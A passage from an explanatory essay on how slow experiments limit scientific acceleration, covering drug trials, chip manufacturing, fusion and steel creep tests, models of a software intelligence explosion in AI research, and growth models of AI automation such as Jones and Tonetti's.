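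Roland finds no effect of AI on overall development speed so far. This is weak evidence about what AI can do, because a typical drug approved in 2025 would have begun its ten years of trials in 2015, long before today's AI systems existed. Programmes that started with AI-designed drugs in the 2020s will give a fairer test in the 2030s, or sooner if they move much faster than usual.

AI could also speed up trials already under way more directly. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026) reports a Tufts University analysis which found that AI tools could save months in cancer trials on recruiting patients, monitoring them and interpreting data. Recruitment takes the largest share of time in the breakdown above, so these savings may matter more than faster discovery. If AI halved recruitment time in all three phases, it would save about two years, though matching patients to trials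 more efficiently cannot help where too few people have the disease.

### Chips, fusion machines and hot steel

Engineers face similar delays. An advanced computer chip takes roughly three months to manufacture because machines build it one layer at a time. A team that needed to see each finished chip before designing the next could therefore complete about four rounds a year.

Much of that time is queuing. In the simplest model of a queue, where jobs arrive at random and vary randomly in length, a job spends on average

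processing time / (1 − u)

at a machine that is busy for a share u of the time. At 90% busy, a job takes ten times as long as the processing alone, and at 50% busy it takes twice as long. Real factories schedule their work much better than this, but they too keep expensive machines busy at the price of longer waits. They can rush a few urgent wafers through by letting them skip the queues. A company that cared more about speed than cost could buy more machines, up to the point where only the processing steps themselves were left. The same holds for shared instruments in biology laboratories.

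In fusion research, building the machine takes far longer than running an experiment on it. A pulse of hot gas usually lasts seconds or minutes, and researchers can run many in a day. But the European machine JET took about five years to build before its first pulse in 1983. The partners in ITER, its much larger successor, signed their agreement in 2006. Under the schedule they announced in 2024, research will begin in 2034 and use the full fusion fuel from 2039. Since the results from one generation of machines guide the next, a few generations can take up a researcher's whole career. Cheaper construction, smaller machines and better simulations could all shorten the time between generations. Testing how wall materials stand up to years of neutron bombardment is more like a study of ageing, because the damage builds up over time.

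Materials under load may have to last for decades. Steel in a hot pipe slowly stretches, which engineers call creep, and they want to know that it will hold for 100,000 hours, or 11.4 years. They usually shorten the test by making it hotter. A common rule, the Larson–Miller formula, treats two tests at the same stress as equivalent if they have the same value of

P = T · (C + log₁₀ t)

where T is the temperature in kelvins, t is the time to failure in hours, and C is a constant, typically about 20. For 100,000 hours at 550°C, or 823 kelvins, P is 20,575. A test that lasts only 1,000 hours reaches the same value at 895 kelvins, or about 621°C. Heating the steel by another 71 degrees thus turns an 11-year test into one of six weeks.

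The hot test is an early marker and, like one in medicine, can predict the wrong result. At the higher temperature the steel may change in ways that it wouldn't in the pipe, or may not go through a change that would have weakened it over ten years. This has happened with some chromium steels for power stations, which lost strength sooner than engineers had predicted from short tests. Engineers still need long tests for new kinds of steel, although they can run thousands of them side by side. Biologists can seldom speed up a test in a similar way, because a mouse kept at a much higher temperature dies instead of ageing faster.

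### Limits from nature, equipment and rules

A delay can come from nature, from equipment or from rules, and each responds to different remedies.

| Source of the delay | Examples | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | Cell division, the onset of side effects, ageing, creep at working temperature | A valid early marker, or a different experiment |
| Equipment | Queues for chip machines, building a fusion device, too few trial clinics | Money, manufacturing, better engineering |
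| Rules | Regulatory review, required number of trials, ethics approval | Reform, or more staff |

More money can remove equipment delays, and governments can change rules, but neither can remove delays set by natural processes. Recruitment time depends partly on all three. A company can pay for more clinics, and regulators can relax the conditions for joining, but if only 200 people a year develop a disease, a trial that needs 1,000 new patients will take at least five years to recruit them.

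Regulatory delays have shrunk before. The FDA's median review time fell from 26.6 months before 1992, when a law allowed it to charge companies fees, to 9.9 months after 2012. In Australia, most early trials need approval only from an ethics committee, and the company just notifies the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that trials there can start about twice as fast as in the United States. The FDA estimates in *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) that companies can save 6 to 12 months before their first trial if they submit only the manufacturing data required at that stage. This delay comes partly from companies misunderstanding the rules.

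Other reforms save less time than they appear to. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the FDA would normally ask for one large trial with supporting evidence, instead of the usual two trials. Companies often run the two trials at the same time, so dropping one reduces the cost and the number of patients needed but may not bring approval much sooner. According to BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, the agency may still ask for two trials if a drug affects only a short-term outcome or an early marker. A company that saves time by using a marker may therefore not benefit from the new policy.

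Some rules also exist because of a natural delay. The FDA required two months of follow-up for the COVID-19 vaccines because side effects take time to appear. A government could abolish that rule, but doctors would then learn of those effects from patients who had already received the vaccine. The length of a trial therefore depends partly on how much uncertainty people decide to accept.

The spread between fast and slow programmes gives a first clue to the size of the natural limit. In figures from Smith, Hart and colleagues, the fastest tenth of cancer drugs won approval within about 4.9 years, compared with a median of 8.1. For infectious diseases the figures were 4.3 and 7.6 years, and for immune diseases, where doctors often need to observe patients for longer, 6.2 and 9.2. The fastest programmes took between 57% and 67% of the median time, so for those drugs at least, the natural limit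 was no higher than that. But the fast group contains many drugs with dramatic effects on rare diseases, and a drug with a modest effect on a common disease may need a longer trial.

Dated records of individual trials would be much better evidence. They would need to show the day each patient joined, the length of treatment, the day the outcome became measurable, and the time until the next trial began. If the necessary observation added up to one year of a ten-year programme, money and reform could remove most of the delay. If it added up to six years, even perfect administration could not make the programme twice as fast.

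Such records would still cover only the trials that companies chose to run. It is harder to tell whether quicker trials could have replaced them, because that depends on how well early markers predict final outcomes for new kinds of drug. Researchers could test the markers the way they would test a simulator, by publishing predictions before the final outcomes are known. If the predictions hold even for drugs that act in unfamiliar ways, much of today's observation time is avoidable.

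## AI research, where most experiments run on computers

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training a model on a computer and measuring how well it performs, so they don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to fall ill. They can repeat an experiment exactly, watch it while it runs and stop it once the result is clear. Better software also means later experiments need less computation, whereas a better drug doesn't shorten later studies of ageing in mice. AI research is therefore the most favourable case for rapid acceleration among fields that depend heavily on experiments, though it still involves waiting.

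### What still has to wait

A language model is trained in many steps. In each step, it makes predictions, measures its errors and adjusts its parameters slightly. Each step starts from the parameters the previous one produced, so the steps must run in sequence. Suppose a training run takes a million steps of eight seconds each, or 93 days. More chips can share the calculation within a step, but they must exchange their results before the next step can start. If that exchange takes half a second, the million steps will take at least about six days, however many chips are used. More chips can also process more examples in each step, which reduces the number of steps needed, but beyond a certain point extra examples reduce it very little.

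Computing power also limits how many experiments can run at once. A company with 100,000 chips can use all of them for one large run or 1,000 for each of a hundred small ones. This limit is harder to separate from the need to work in sequence than it is in biology, because extra chips can also make a single run faster, until the run can't be divided among any more of them.

Most of the computing in AI research goes into experiments. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which Trammell co-wrote, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson wrote that training one of the best models took about three months, while companies released such models one to two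 years apart. Training therefore took only an eighth to a quarter of the time between models, so faster research could shorten that time a lot before training became the main delay.

### When better software speeds up its own improvement

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, asks whether progress would keep accelerating if AI systems did all AI research and the number of chips stayed fixed. The chips that train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expected the number to reach millions within a few years. The first AI researchers might need a lot of computing time. If an AI needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. More efficient software would reduce the computing time needed.

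In their simple example of the feedback, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, the first three last 2 months, 1.5 months and about five weeks, and all the later ones would be finished within eight months of the start.

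The outcome depends on how often software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Eth and Davidson call this number r. Each new doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, but twice as many researchers are available to do it. Hence

length of a doubling / length of the previous doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In the standard growth equation, r is the parallelisation exponent λ divided by the difficulty exponent β, so this means λ is larger than β. The table assumes the first doubling takes a month.

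| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Software efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 3.3 months | 46 times higher after a year |
| 1 | Same length | 1 month | 4,096 times higher after a year |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 14 days | Infinite after 5.6 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 5 days | Infinite after 2.7 months |

No real software becomes infinitely efficient, and Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches physical limits. The top row shows that progress can be very fast for a year even when it is slowing down.

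Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For image recognition, researchers at Epoch AI found a central value of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central values for other software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson adjust upwards to a best guess of 1 to 4, because these figures mostly leave out improvements made after training and abilities that earlier models lacked.

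But these estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly, which is the weakness Chan and colleagues warn about. Each new scale of computing also offered easy improvements that nobody had looked for yet. For a world with a fixed number of chips, Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2. This range includes values above and below 1, so their evidence leaves open whether progress would accelerate. The adjustments are also about as large as the differences they are meant to settle, and they rest largely on judgement.

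### Shorter training runs

If each new generation of AI needs a three-month training run, researchers can complete only four generations a year. Eth and Davidson answer that companies can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. In their example, runs take two months at first, and better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. The company could then train a model 30 times as large (measured by what the training achieves) in the same two months, or one ten times as large in a third of the time.

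If the company makes the second choice in every generation, its runs take 60 days, then 20, then about 7, and so on. All the runs after the first add up to only 30 days. But about a third of the doublings in efficiency then go into speed, leaving two thirds to make the models more capable. Companies have so far had little reason to make this choice, but they would have a strong one if a model became outdated while still in training.

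Whether a run can shrink this much depends on the kind of improvement. In the million-step run above, an algorithm that learns as much in 100,000 steps shortens training from 93 days to about nine. An algorithm that does the calculation in each step in a tenth of the time, but leaves the exchange between chips at half a second, shortens it to about 14 days. Speeding up the calculation further cannot bring it below about six days. By Ord's argument about generation times, if runs have any minimum length, progress cannot become infinite by a fixed date, but even six-day runs would allow 60 generations a year.

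In a note on retraining, Davidson estimates how much training runs would slow an acceleration in research. His central guess is that software efficiency must double about five times before research goes twice as fast. If a cycle consists of research followed by training, a company must halve both to halve the cycle. Five doublings halve the research time, and a sixth, used entirely to speed up training, halves the training time. Progress still accelerates, but halving the cycle takes six doublings instead of five. In the extreme case where one doubling is enough to make research twice as fast, retraining would raise the number from one to two, a proportionally much larger delay.

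This calculation assumes that runs have been getting shorter all along. Davidson also built a simple simulation in which automation arrives suddenly, when training still takes 100 days and research is already about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table shows how many months pass between automation and infinite efficiency in the simulation.

| Efficiency doublings needed to double research speed | No retraining | First run takes 100 days | First run takes 30 days |
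|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the acceleration take two to three and a half times as long, which is a serious delay but doesn't prevent it. The delay might matter a great deal to a government that had 16 months to react instead of five. The simulation with retraining also gives half of the computing power to training, while the one without it uses all of it for research. Some of the difference may therefore come from having less computing power for research, and would remain even if training runs were instant.

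Davidson assumes that a company can split a training run across enough chips, and says that retraining could slow progress much more if it can't. On the other hand, the simulation leaves out most improvements that don't need a new training run, such as better instructions and tools for an existing model.

### The ceiling set by a fixed number of chips

Even if training time is no obstacle, AI researchers may run out of computing power for experiments. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson examines this objection with the same kind of average that Jones uses. He treats thinking and computing power as the two inputs and gives them equal weight:

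S = (0.5 · thinking^ρ + 0.5 · computing^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Both inputs, thinking and computing power, start at 1. If the substitution parameter ρ is negative, the thinking term shrinks to zero as thinking grows without limit, and with computing power still at 1, research speed approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2 this is 0.5^(−5), so software could improve at most 32 times as fast as today.

| ρ | 1,000 times as much thinking | 100,000 times as much | Unlimited thinking |
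|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times as fast | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 4.9 times | 5.5 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 20 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 18 times | 66 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 32 times | 316 times | No ceiling |

These speeds apply before improvements become harder to find. Once research is close to its ceiling, adding AI researchers no longer makes up for the growing difficulty, so progress slows.

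Researchers at Epoch AI suggested that ρ might be about −0.4, a value taken from American manufacturing. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Davidson, responding to the Epoch researchers, thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

Most of his reasons are that the economic estimates fit this case poorly. Like the estimates for research in general, they come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by perhaps only a factor of two. They also measure only the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. And they tend to be lower over short periods than over long ones, because firms need time to find production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Very fast AI researchers might need only weeks to reorganise their work.

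Davidson also thinks the low ceilings are implausible in themselves. With unlimited superintelligent help, researchers could improve every part of the software, design far better experiments and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. He finds it hard to believe that this would speed up progress less than tenfold, and he doubts that the ceiling is below 30. This is his most direct argument, but it relies on his intuition and on talks with AI researchers. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

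The result also depends on the equal weights. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If computing power made up the rest and the weights match these shares, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to less than 8. Davidson's preferred range for ρ therefore doesn't guarantee the high speeds he finds plausible.

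### Small experiments and large models

Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments, and chips are only a way to run them. If software becomes ten times as efficient, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments with models of the same ability, so the number of experiments can grow even though computing power is fixed.

Small experiments help only if they give useful answers about large models. Sometimes they do, as when OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But some methods work only at large scale. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers may do nothing for a system as weak as GPT-2, though it greatly improved later ones. Researchers who had only small models might have discarded the idea.

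A sceptic can therefore say that the scarce input is experiments close in size to the largest training runs. If those runs use all the efficiency gains to become larger, the number of experiments that can be run at a hundredth of their size never increases. Davidson replies that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, but algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence that progress does not strictly depend on experiments of that size. It is weaker evidence about a company with a thousand times as many researchers as now, since a limit that researchers have hardly noticed so far could hold back a much larger workforce.

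Direct measurements haven't settled whether researchers and computing can replace each other in AI research. Whitfill and Wu compared how AI companies divided their spending between the two as prices changed. Their estimates ranged from easy substitution to none at all, depending on how they measured experiments.

Another finding supports the sceptics. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach and others found faster improvement in algorithms for large models than for small ones, about 2.5-fold a year compared with 1.5-fold. Some improvements may therefore help little without more computing power. But the difference may instead have arisen because companies expected to train ever larger models, which gave their researchers reason to look for methods that worked at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might find more improvements that suit the models they could still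 train.

Davidson gives the most weight to the broader point that AI can be improved in several ways, and it is enough for one of them to work without large experiments. If small models turn out to be a poor guide to large ones, for example, researchers might still make a lot of progress by building better tools around existing large models.

Given these considerations, he puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40%. He defines such an explosion as software improvements alone multiplying the effective computing power used in training by at least 100,000 within a year. He adds that he could easily change his mind about the estimate.

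### Slow companies and interviewed researchers

A thought experiment from 2025 is about how much AI researchers would achieve if they had less time to think. It compares three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of computing, equal to ten million advanced chips running for a year.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
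| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Typical of a leading AI company | Mixed, including some of the best | Equal to the world's best 100 |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The automated company stands for a real one whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. They do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year, so the chips seem 50 times slower to them.

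Most people would expect the slow company to achieve far less in its week than the normal company does in its year. The author guesses that the normal company would need a tenth of its year or less to match the slow company's progress. If losing so much thinking slows progress that much, gaining as much should speed it up by about the same factor, unless human researchers happen to be at the point where more thinking stops being useful. On this reasoning, the automated company would make progress at least ten times as fast as the normal one, and the author's best guess is 20 times.

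Several readers objected that the slow company looks worse than it should. Today's methods suit today's ratio of researchers to chips, and a company that suddenly had one week and 500 million chips could not complete an ordinary training run. If the industry had always worked under those conditions, it would have developed much faster training and relied more on automatic searches. Such a company might do reasonably well, but it is hard to picture clearly enough to compare with a normal one. Another reader said that 50 times as many groups might just find the same insights 50 times. The author answered that even with a very pessimistic parallelisation exponent of 0.4, 50 times as many researchers would get about five times as much done, and the automated researchers would still think much faster.

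The most telling objection about waiting was that 500 million chips for a week are not equivalent to 200,000 chips for fifty years. Training steps must run in sequence, so a week may be too short however many chips there are. The author agreed, and asked readers to set this aside by imagining that the slow company's chips were also 50 times as fast. The thought experiment therefore tests how far thinking can make up for limited computing power, and leaves out the delay from training runs. In a real automated company, researchers would do 12 years' worth of thinking during a three-month training run, and only four such runs would fit into a calendar year.

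AI researchers themselves gave a similar range a year earlier. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews held in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person, did the company's work while computing power kept growing at its usual rate. The researchers guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast with this 900-fold increase in thinking.

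Most of them said the main limit was the time experiments take to run, and one said that experiments already had to wait for chips. They disagreed about how much it would help to design experiments better. One thought that people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could choose. Another suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value, so better choices could help a lot. They expected small experiments to gain most, since writing the code for these often took longer than running it.

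In Davidson's formula with fixed computing power, a 900-fold increase in thinking gives a twofold speedup at ρ = −1 and a 20-fold speedup at about ρ = −0.07. The five researchers' guesses therefore cover nearly the whole range in dispute. The researchers gave their interviews before AI agents did much of the coding at their companies, so the interviews are mainly useful as a record of what insiders expected.

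### What the first AI-assisted research shows

By 2026 AI systems were doing a large part of this work. Anthropic said its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. But Anthropic also said it found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

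Slow experiments could explain this gap, but so could several other things. Writing code is only part of research. Even if it had taken half of everyone's time and became eight times as fast, research overall would be only 1.8 times as fast, by Amdahl's formula. The additional code may be less valuable than the code people used to write, or people may not be able to review it fast enough. Some of the extra effort may have gone into keeping up the old pace while improvements became harder to find. The numbers on code fit all of these explanations, and only some of the explanations would still apply once AI systems did everything.

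Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback more directly. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score, and ask how much each additional point adds to research effort. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per point) × (points gained as software improves) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have grown about threefold a year. They estimate the last factor at 6.5, based on past models. One more point on the index must then raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

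Cunningham and colleagues test this by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if that were true and AI had given no help at the start, productivity would have risen by about 9% per point. This is well below the threshold, which would have required research effort to rise nearly twelvefold over the 16 points. They also think the staff overestimated the benefit. They conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

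This conclusion depends heavily on how fast software is improving. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when all kinds of improvement are counted. If that is right and research effort still grows threefold a year, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% from the staff's reports. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may well be growing faster than before.

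The rate of efficiency improvement is also the largest uncertainty in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Tadepalli separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, which is how much of this work each chip can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold research back. If AI can do more tasks but is no more efficient, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more work. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and an explosion requires both to be above 1.

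For efficiency, Tadepalli divides its growth rate of 0.92 a year by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86, and gets 1.07. For the range of tasks, he starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in time taken by a skilled person, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needed people. Counting only the part of this growth that comes from software, he gets 3.45.

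Both central values are above 1, but the first only barely. When Tadepalli varied all his assumptions within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. Knowing the true rate of efficiency improvement would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing everything else in the model. The other estimates he lists for the return on efficiency have central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, including 1.2 from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

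Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers. It has no training runs, and its experiments use no chips, so his 49% does not account for the delays described at the start of this section. Those delays could slow or stop some of the simulated explosions, and nothing in the model would offset that effect.

An acceleration could also stall because AI improves only part of the process. Cunningham and colleagues describe a task that requires two calculations. If both need the same amount of computing at first and AI reduces one to almost nothing, the total falls by about half and stays there until someone improves the other. They think such spurts are likely, especially in tasks where a computer can check quickly whether a change worked. A company's models might rapidly become cheaper to run for several months while its search for a new way to train them continues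 at the old pace.

### Experiments on research itself

Because AI research runs on computers, it is unusually easy to experiment on the research process. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, using AI agents as the labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would help to show whether labour or computing power is in short supply. To learn how much waiting for results slows research, the survey would also have to ask how much more they would achieve if each run took half as long but the total number of runs stayed the same.

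Trammell's proposed tests with growing groups of AI agents could use the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible on eight chips. Contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three. Each attempt is therefore quick and cheap, and the result is a single number that needs no interpretation.

Suppose groups of 1, 10 and 100 agents start from the same past record, and researchers measure how long each group takes to reach the same improvement. If the standard equation holds with λ at 0.75, ten agents should be 5.6 times as fast as one, and a hundred should be 32 times as fast. If a hundred agents are hardly faster than ten, the group has reached a ceiling of the kind Trammell describes. Without a shared target, a large group might slow down only because it had already used up the easy ideas.

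The researchers would need to choose the amount of computing power just as carefully. If all groups share the same eight chips, a hundred agents may spend most of the day queuing, and the test measures throughput. If each agent has its own chips, the test comes closer to measuring coordination and the need to work in sequence. The researchers could separate those two by delaying every result by an hour or a day. If the delay slows a group greatly, the group depends on learning from each result before it tries the next idea. A group that hardly slows down has found enough independent ideas to test while it waits.

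A related METR study, published in July 2026, uses NanoGPT to measure how well AI systems optimise software for a given amount of spending. Measuring total spending is not enough to find Trammell's ceiling, because one agent working for a hundred hours can cost as much as a hundred agents working for one hour. A single test would also show the ceiling for only one generation of AI. Trammell's argument depends on how quickly the ceiling rises, so researchers would have to repeat the test with each new generation.

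The speedrun results may also be too optimistic a guide to larger models. Many improvements to a small training program are probably separable, so agents can find them independently and combine them later. Developers of a leading model have to check whether the improvements still work together at full size, and each check can take weeks. A harder test would score the agents on a model a thousand times as large as the ones they could experiment on.

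## What a limit on experiments does to economic growth

Faster research doesn't raise economic growth by the same proportion. New technology has to reach the farms, factories, hospitals and offices that produce most of what people buy, and an economy can also grow by making more use of technology it already has. How much a limit on experiments slows growth therefore depends on how much growth comes from new technology and how much people spend in the fields where experiments are slow.

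### An illustration with three-month rounds

Suppose that productivity throughout an economy depends on one chain of trials. Each round raises productivity by 10% and takes at least three months, because the trials themselves take that long. The numbers are only an illustration, not estimates. At most four rounds fit into a year, so productivity growth cannot exceed

1.10⁴ − 1 = 46% a year

however many researchers there are. That is still more than twenty times the 2% a year at which American income per person has grown since 1870. It also leaves plenty of room for explosive growth as Clancy and Besiroglu defined it, at about 20% a year. The limit becomes tight only when rounds are much longer. If a round took three years, productivity could grow by at most 3.2% a year.

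Adding researchers doesn't make room for a fifth round of experiments in the year, but it may increase what each of the four rounds achieves. If better-chosen trials raised the gain per round from 10% to 20%, the limit on growth would rise to 107% a year. Running two separate chains of experiments that improve different parts of the same product would have about the same effect, because their gains multiply. A minimum time per round therefore limits growth only if what one round can achieve is also limited.

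What happens in the long run depends on how the rounds change as technology advances.

- **A one-time rise in level.** If each round gains a tenth less than the one before (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), productivity levels off at 2.65 times where it started.
- **A permanently higher growth rate.** If every round brings 10% and takes three months, productivity keeps growing at 46% a year.
- **Continuing acceleration.** If each round brings 10% and also makes the next one 5% shorter, the rounds take 3 months, 2.85 months, 2.71 months and so on. These times add up to 3/(1 − 0.95) = 60 months. Endless rounds then fit into five years, and productivity becomes infinite.

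The table shows productivity as a multiple of its starting level.

| Time since the start | Each round gains a tenth less | Every round the same | Each round 5% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 years | 2.0 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 4 years | 2.2 | 4.6 | 19 |
| 5 years | 2.3 | 6.7 | Infinite |
| 10 years | 2.6 | 45 | – |

After one year the three paths are almost the same, so early growth figures would hardly help anyone tell which path an economy was on.

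Physical limits prevent the infinite result. If each round has a minimum length, growth eventually stops accelerating and becomes steady, though possibly still very fast. With a minimum of one month, the rounds get shorter for about three and a half years, after which productivity grows at 214% a year. With a minimum of two months, growth settles at 77% a year.

Products also have limits of their own. A solar panel that turns a quarter of sunlight into electricity can improve at most fourfold, or about 14 successive improvements of 10%. If every product had such a limit and people stopped inventing new kinds of product, even steady growth would eventually stop, amounting to a one-time rise. Land, energy and raw materials could run short before products reached those limits. At 214% growth a year, productivity would be about 93,000 times higher after ten years, and it is hard to imagine an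 economy supplying enough materials for that.

### Tasks that stay slow

Growth models usually don't include rounds of experiments. In many of them, growth is slow because some tasks improve slowly. Suppose a worker makes a product by doing two tasks that take an hour each. Machines double the speed of one task every year, while the other never gets faster. The product takes 2 hours at first, then 1.5, then 1.25, then 1.125. Output per worker grows by 33% in the first year, 20% in the second and 11% in the third, and it can never exceed twice its starting level. After three years, the slow task takes up 89% of working time. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who used it to explain why services such as live music become more expensive compared with manufactured goods.

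The model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, which Clancy used in his debate with Besiroglu, applies this idea to AI. In the model, growth can continue if machines keep taking over tasks from people. Suppose machines are already so productive that only the human tasks hold output back, and that the number of human tasks falls by 2% a year. Each remaining task then gets about 2% more workers every year, and if the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, output also grows by about 2% a year. This is one possible explanation for why growth stayed steady during a century of automation.

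According to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), Aghion and his co-authors emphasise that such bottlenecks may limit growth, but also find that growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research.

The model sets no minimum time for an experiment and assumes that adding workers to a slow task always helps. If it included waits that extra workers cannot shorten, automating all research would not be enough to make ideas arrive ever faster.

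### Weak links and a slow explosion

Charles Jones, who co-wrote that earlier model, and Christopher Tonetti use American data to ask how quickly growth would accelerate. They call the slow tasks "weak links". They set the elasticity of substitution among tasks at 0.3, which means a substitution parameter ρ of about −2.3. This makes bottlenecks in their economy tighter than those Benjamin Jones assumes for research, where ρ is −1.

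If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(−1/ρ)

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would produce a one-time rise in output of 0.9%, or 2% if ρ were −1. If AI became infinitely productive at half of all work, which accounts for a third of the economy, the one-time rise would be about 19%. Even if AI became infinitely productive at 95% of all tasks, output would rise only 3.6-fold, also just once. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

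In their full model, the automated share also grows. Research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They simulate one future in which automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, and another in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Automation continues as before | Machines improve as in computing |
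|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

These figures come from the March 2026 version. In January, Jones and Tonetti put income 4% above trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a set of slides from May by Charles Jones (2026), gives 15% where the March version gives 13%. The fast scenario has become faster, with growth reaching 13% by 2040.

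The revisions are small compared with the uncertainty in the data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each period. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lead of machines over people could be as small as 0.1 percentage points a year instead of 3.6.

The long-run result is also very sensitive. The strength of the feedback from output to research and back is a number Φ, and if it is below 1, income per person eventually grows at

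Φ · n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, which they set at 1% a year. In the scenario that continues the past, Φ is 0.95, so growth eventually reaches 19% a year. At 0.90 it would reach only 9%, and above 1 it would explode. The approach to the long-run rate is so slow, though, that this hardly affects the next fifty years.

Experiments take no minimum time in this model either. The speed of research is proportional to spending on it, so doubling the spending immediately doubles the speed, with no loss from duplicated work. If automation continues as before, adding a minimum time would change very little for decades. Growth of 2.5% a year could come from one 10% improvement every four years or so, which leaves enough time for many kinds of trial.

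In the fast scenario, a limit on experiments could slow growth a great deal. Suppose slow experiments kept the stock of ideas from growing faster than 3% a year, three times its 2020 rate in the model. If people still did some tasks, but a shrinking share of them, economic growth would settle at about 18% a year instead of exploding. If machines took over every task, growth would keep rising because better machines would build new machines faster, but income would no longer become infinite by any fixed date.

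An investor's blog post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), objects that the predicted slow growth comes from assuming people will keep doing the weakest tasks for decades. Jones and Tonetti's examples of such tasks include rewiring a renovated building and caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night. The post predicts that by about 2030 AI will outdo people at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and that by 2040 the economy will be growing by at least 30% a year. These predictions are based mostly on AI's rapid progress at computer work, which may be a poor guide to progress in robots.

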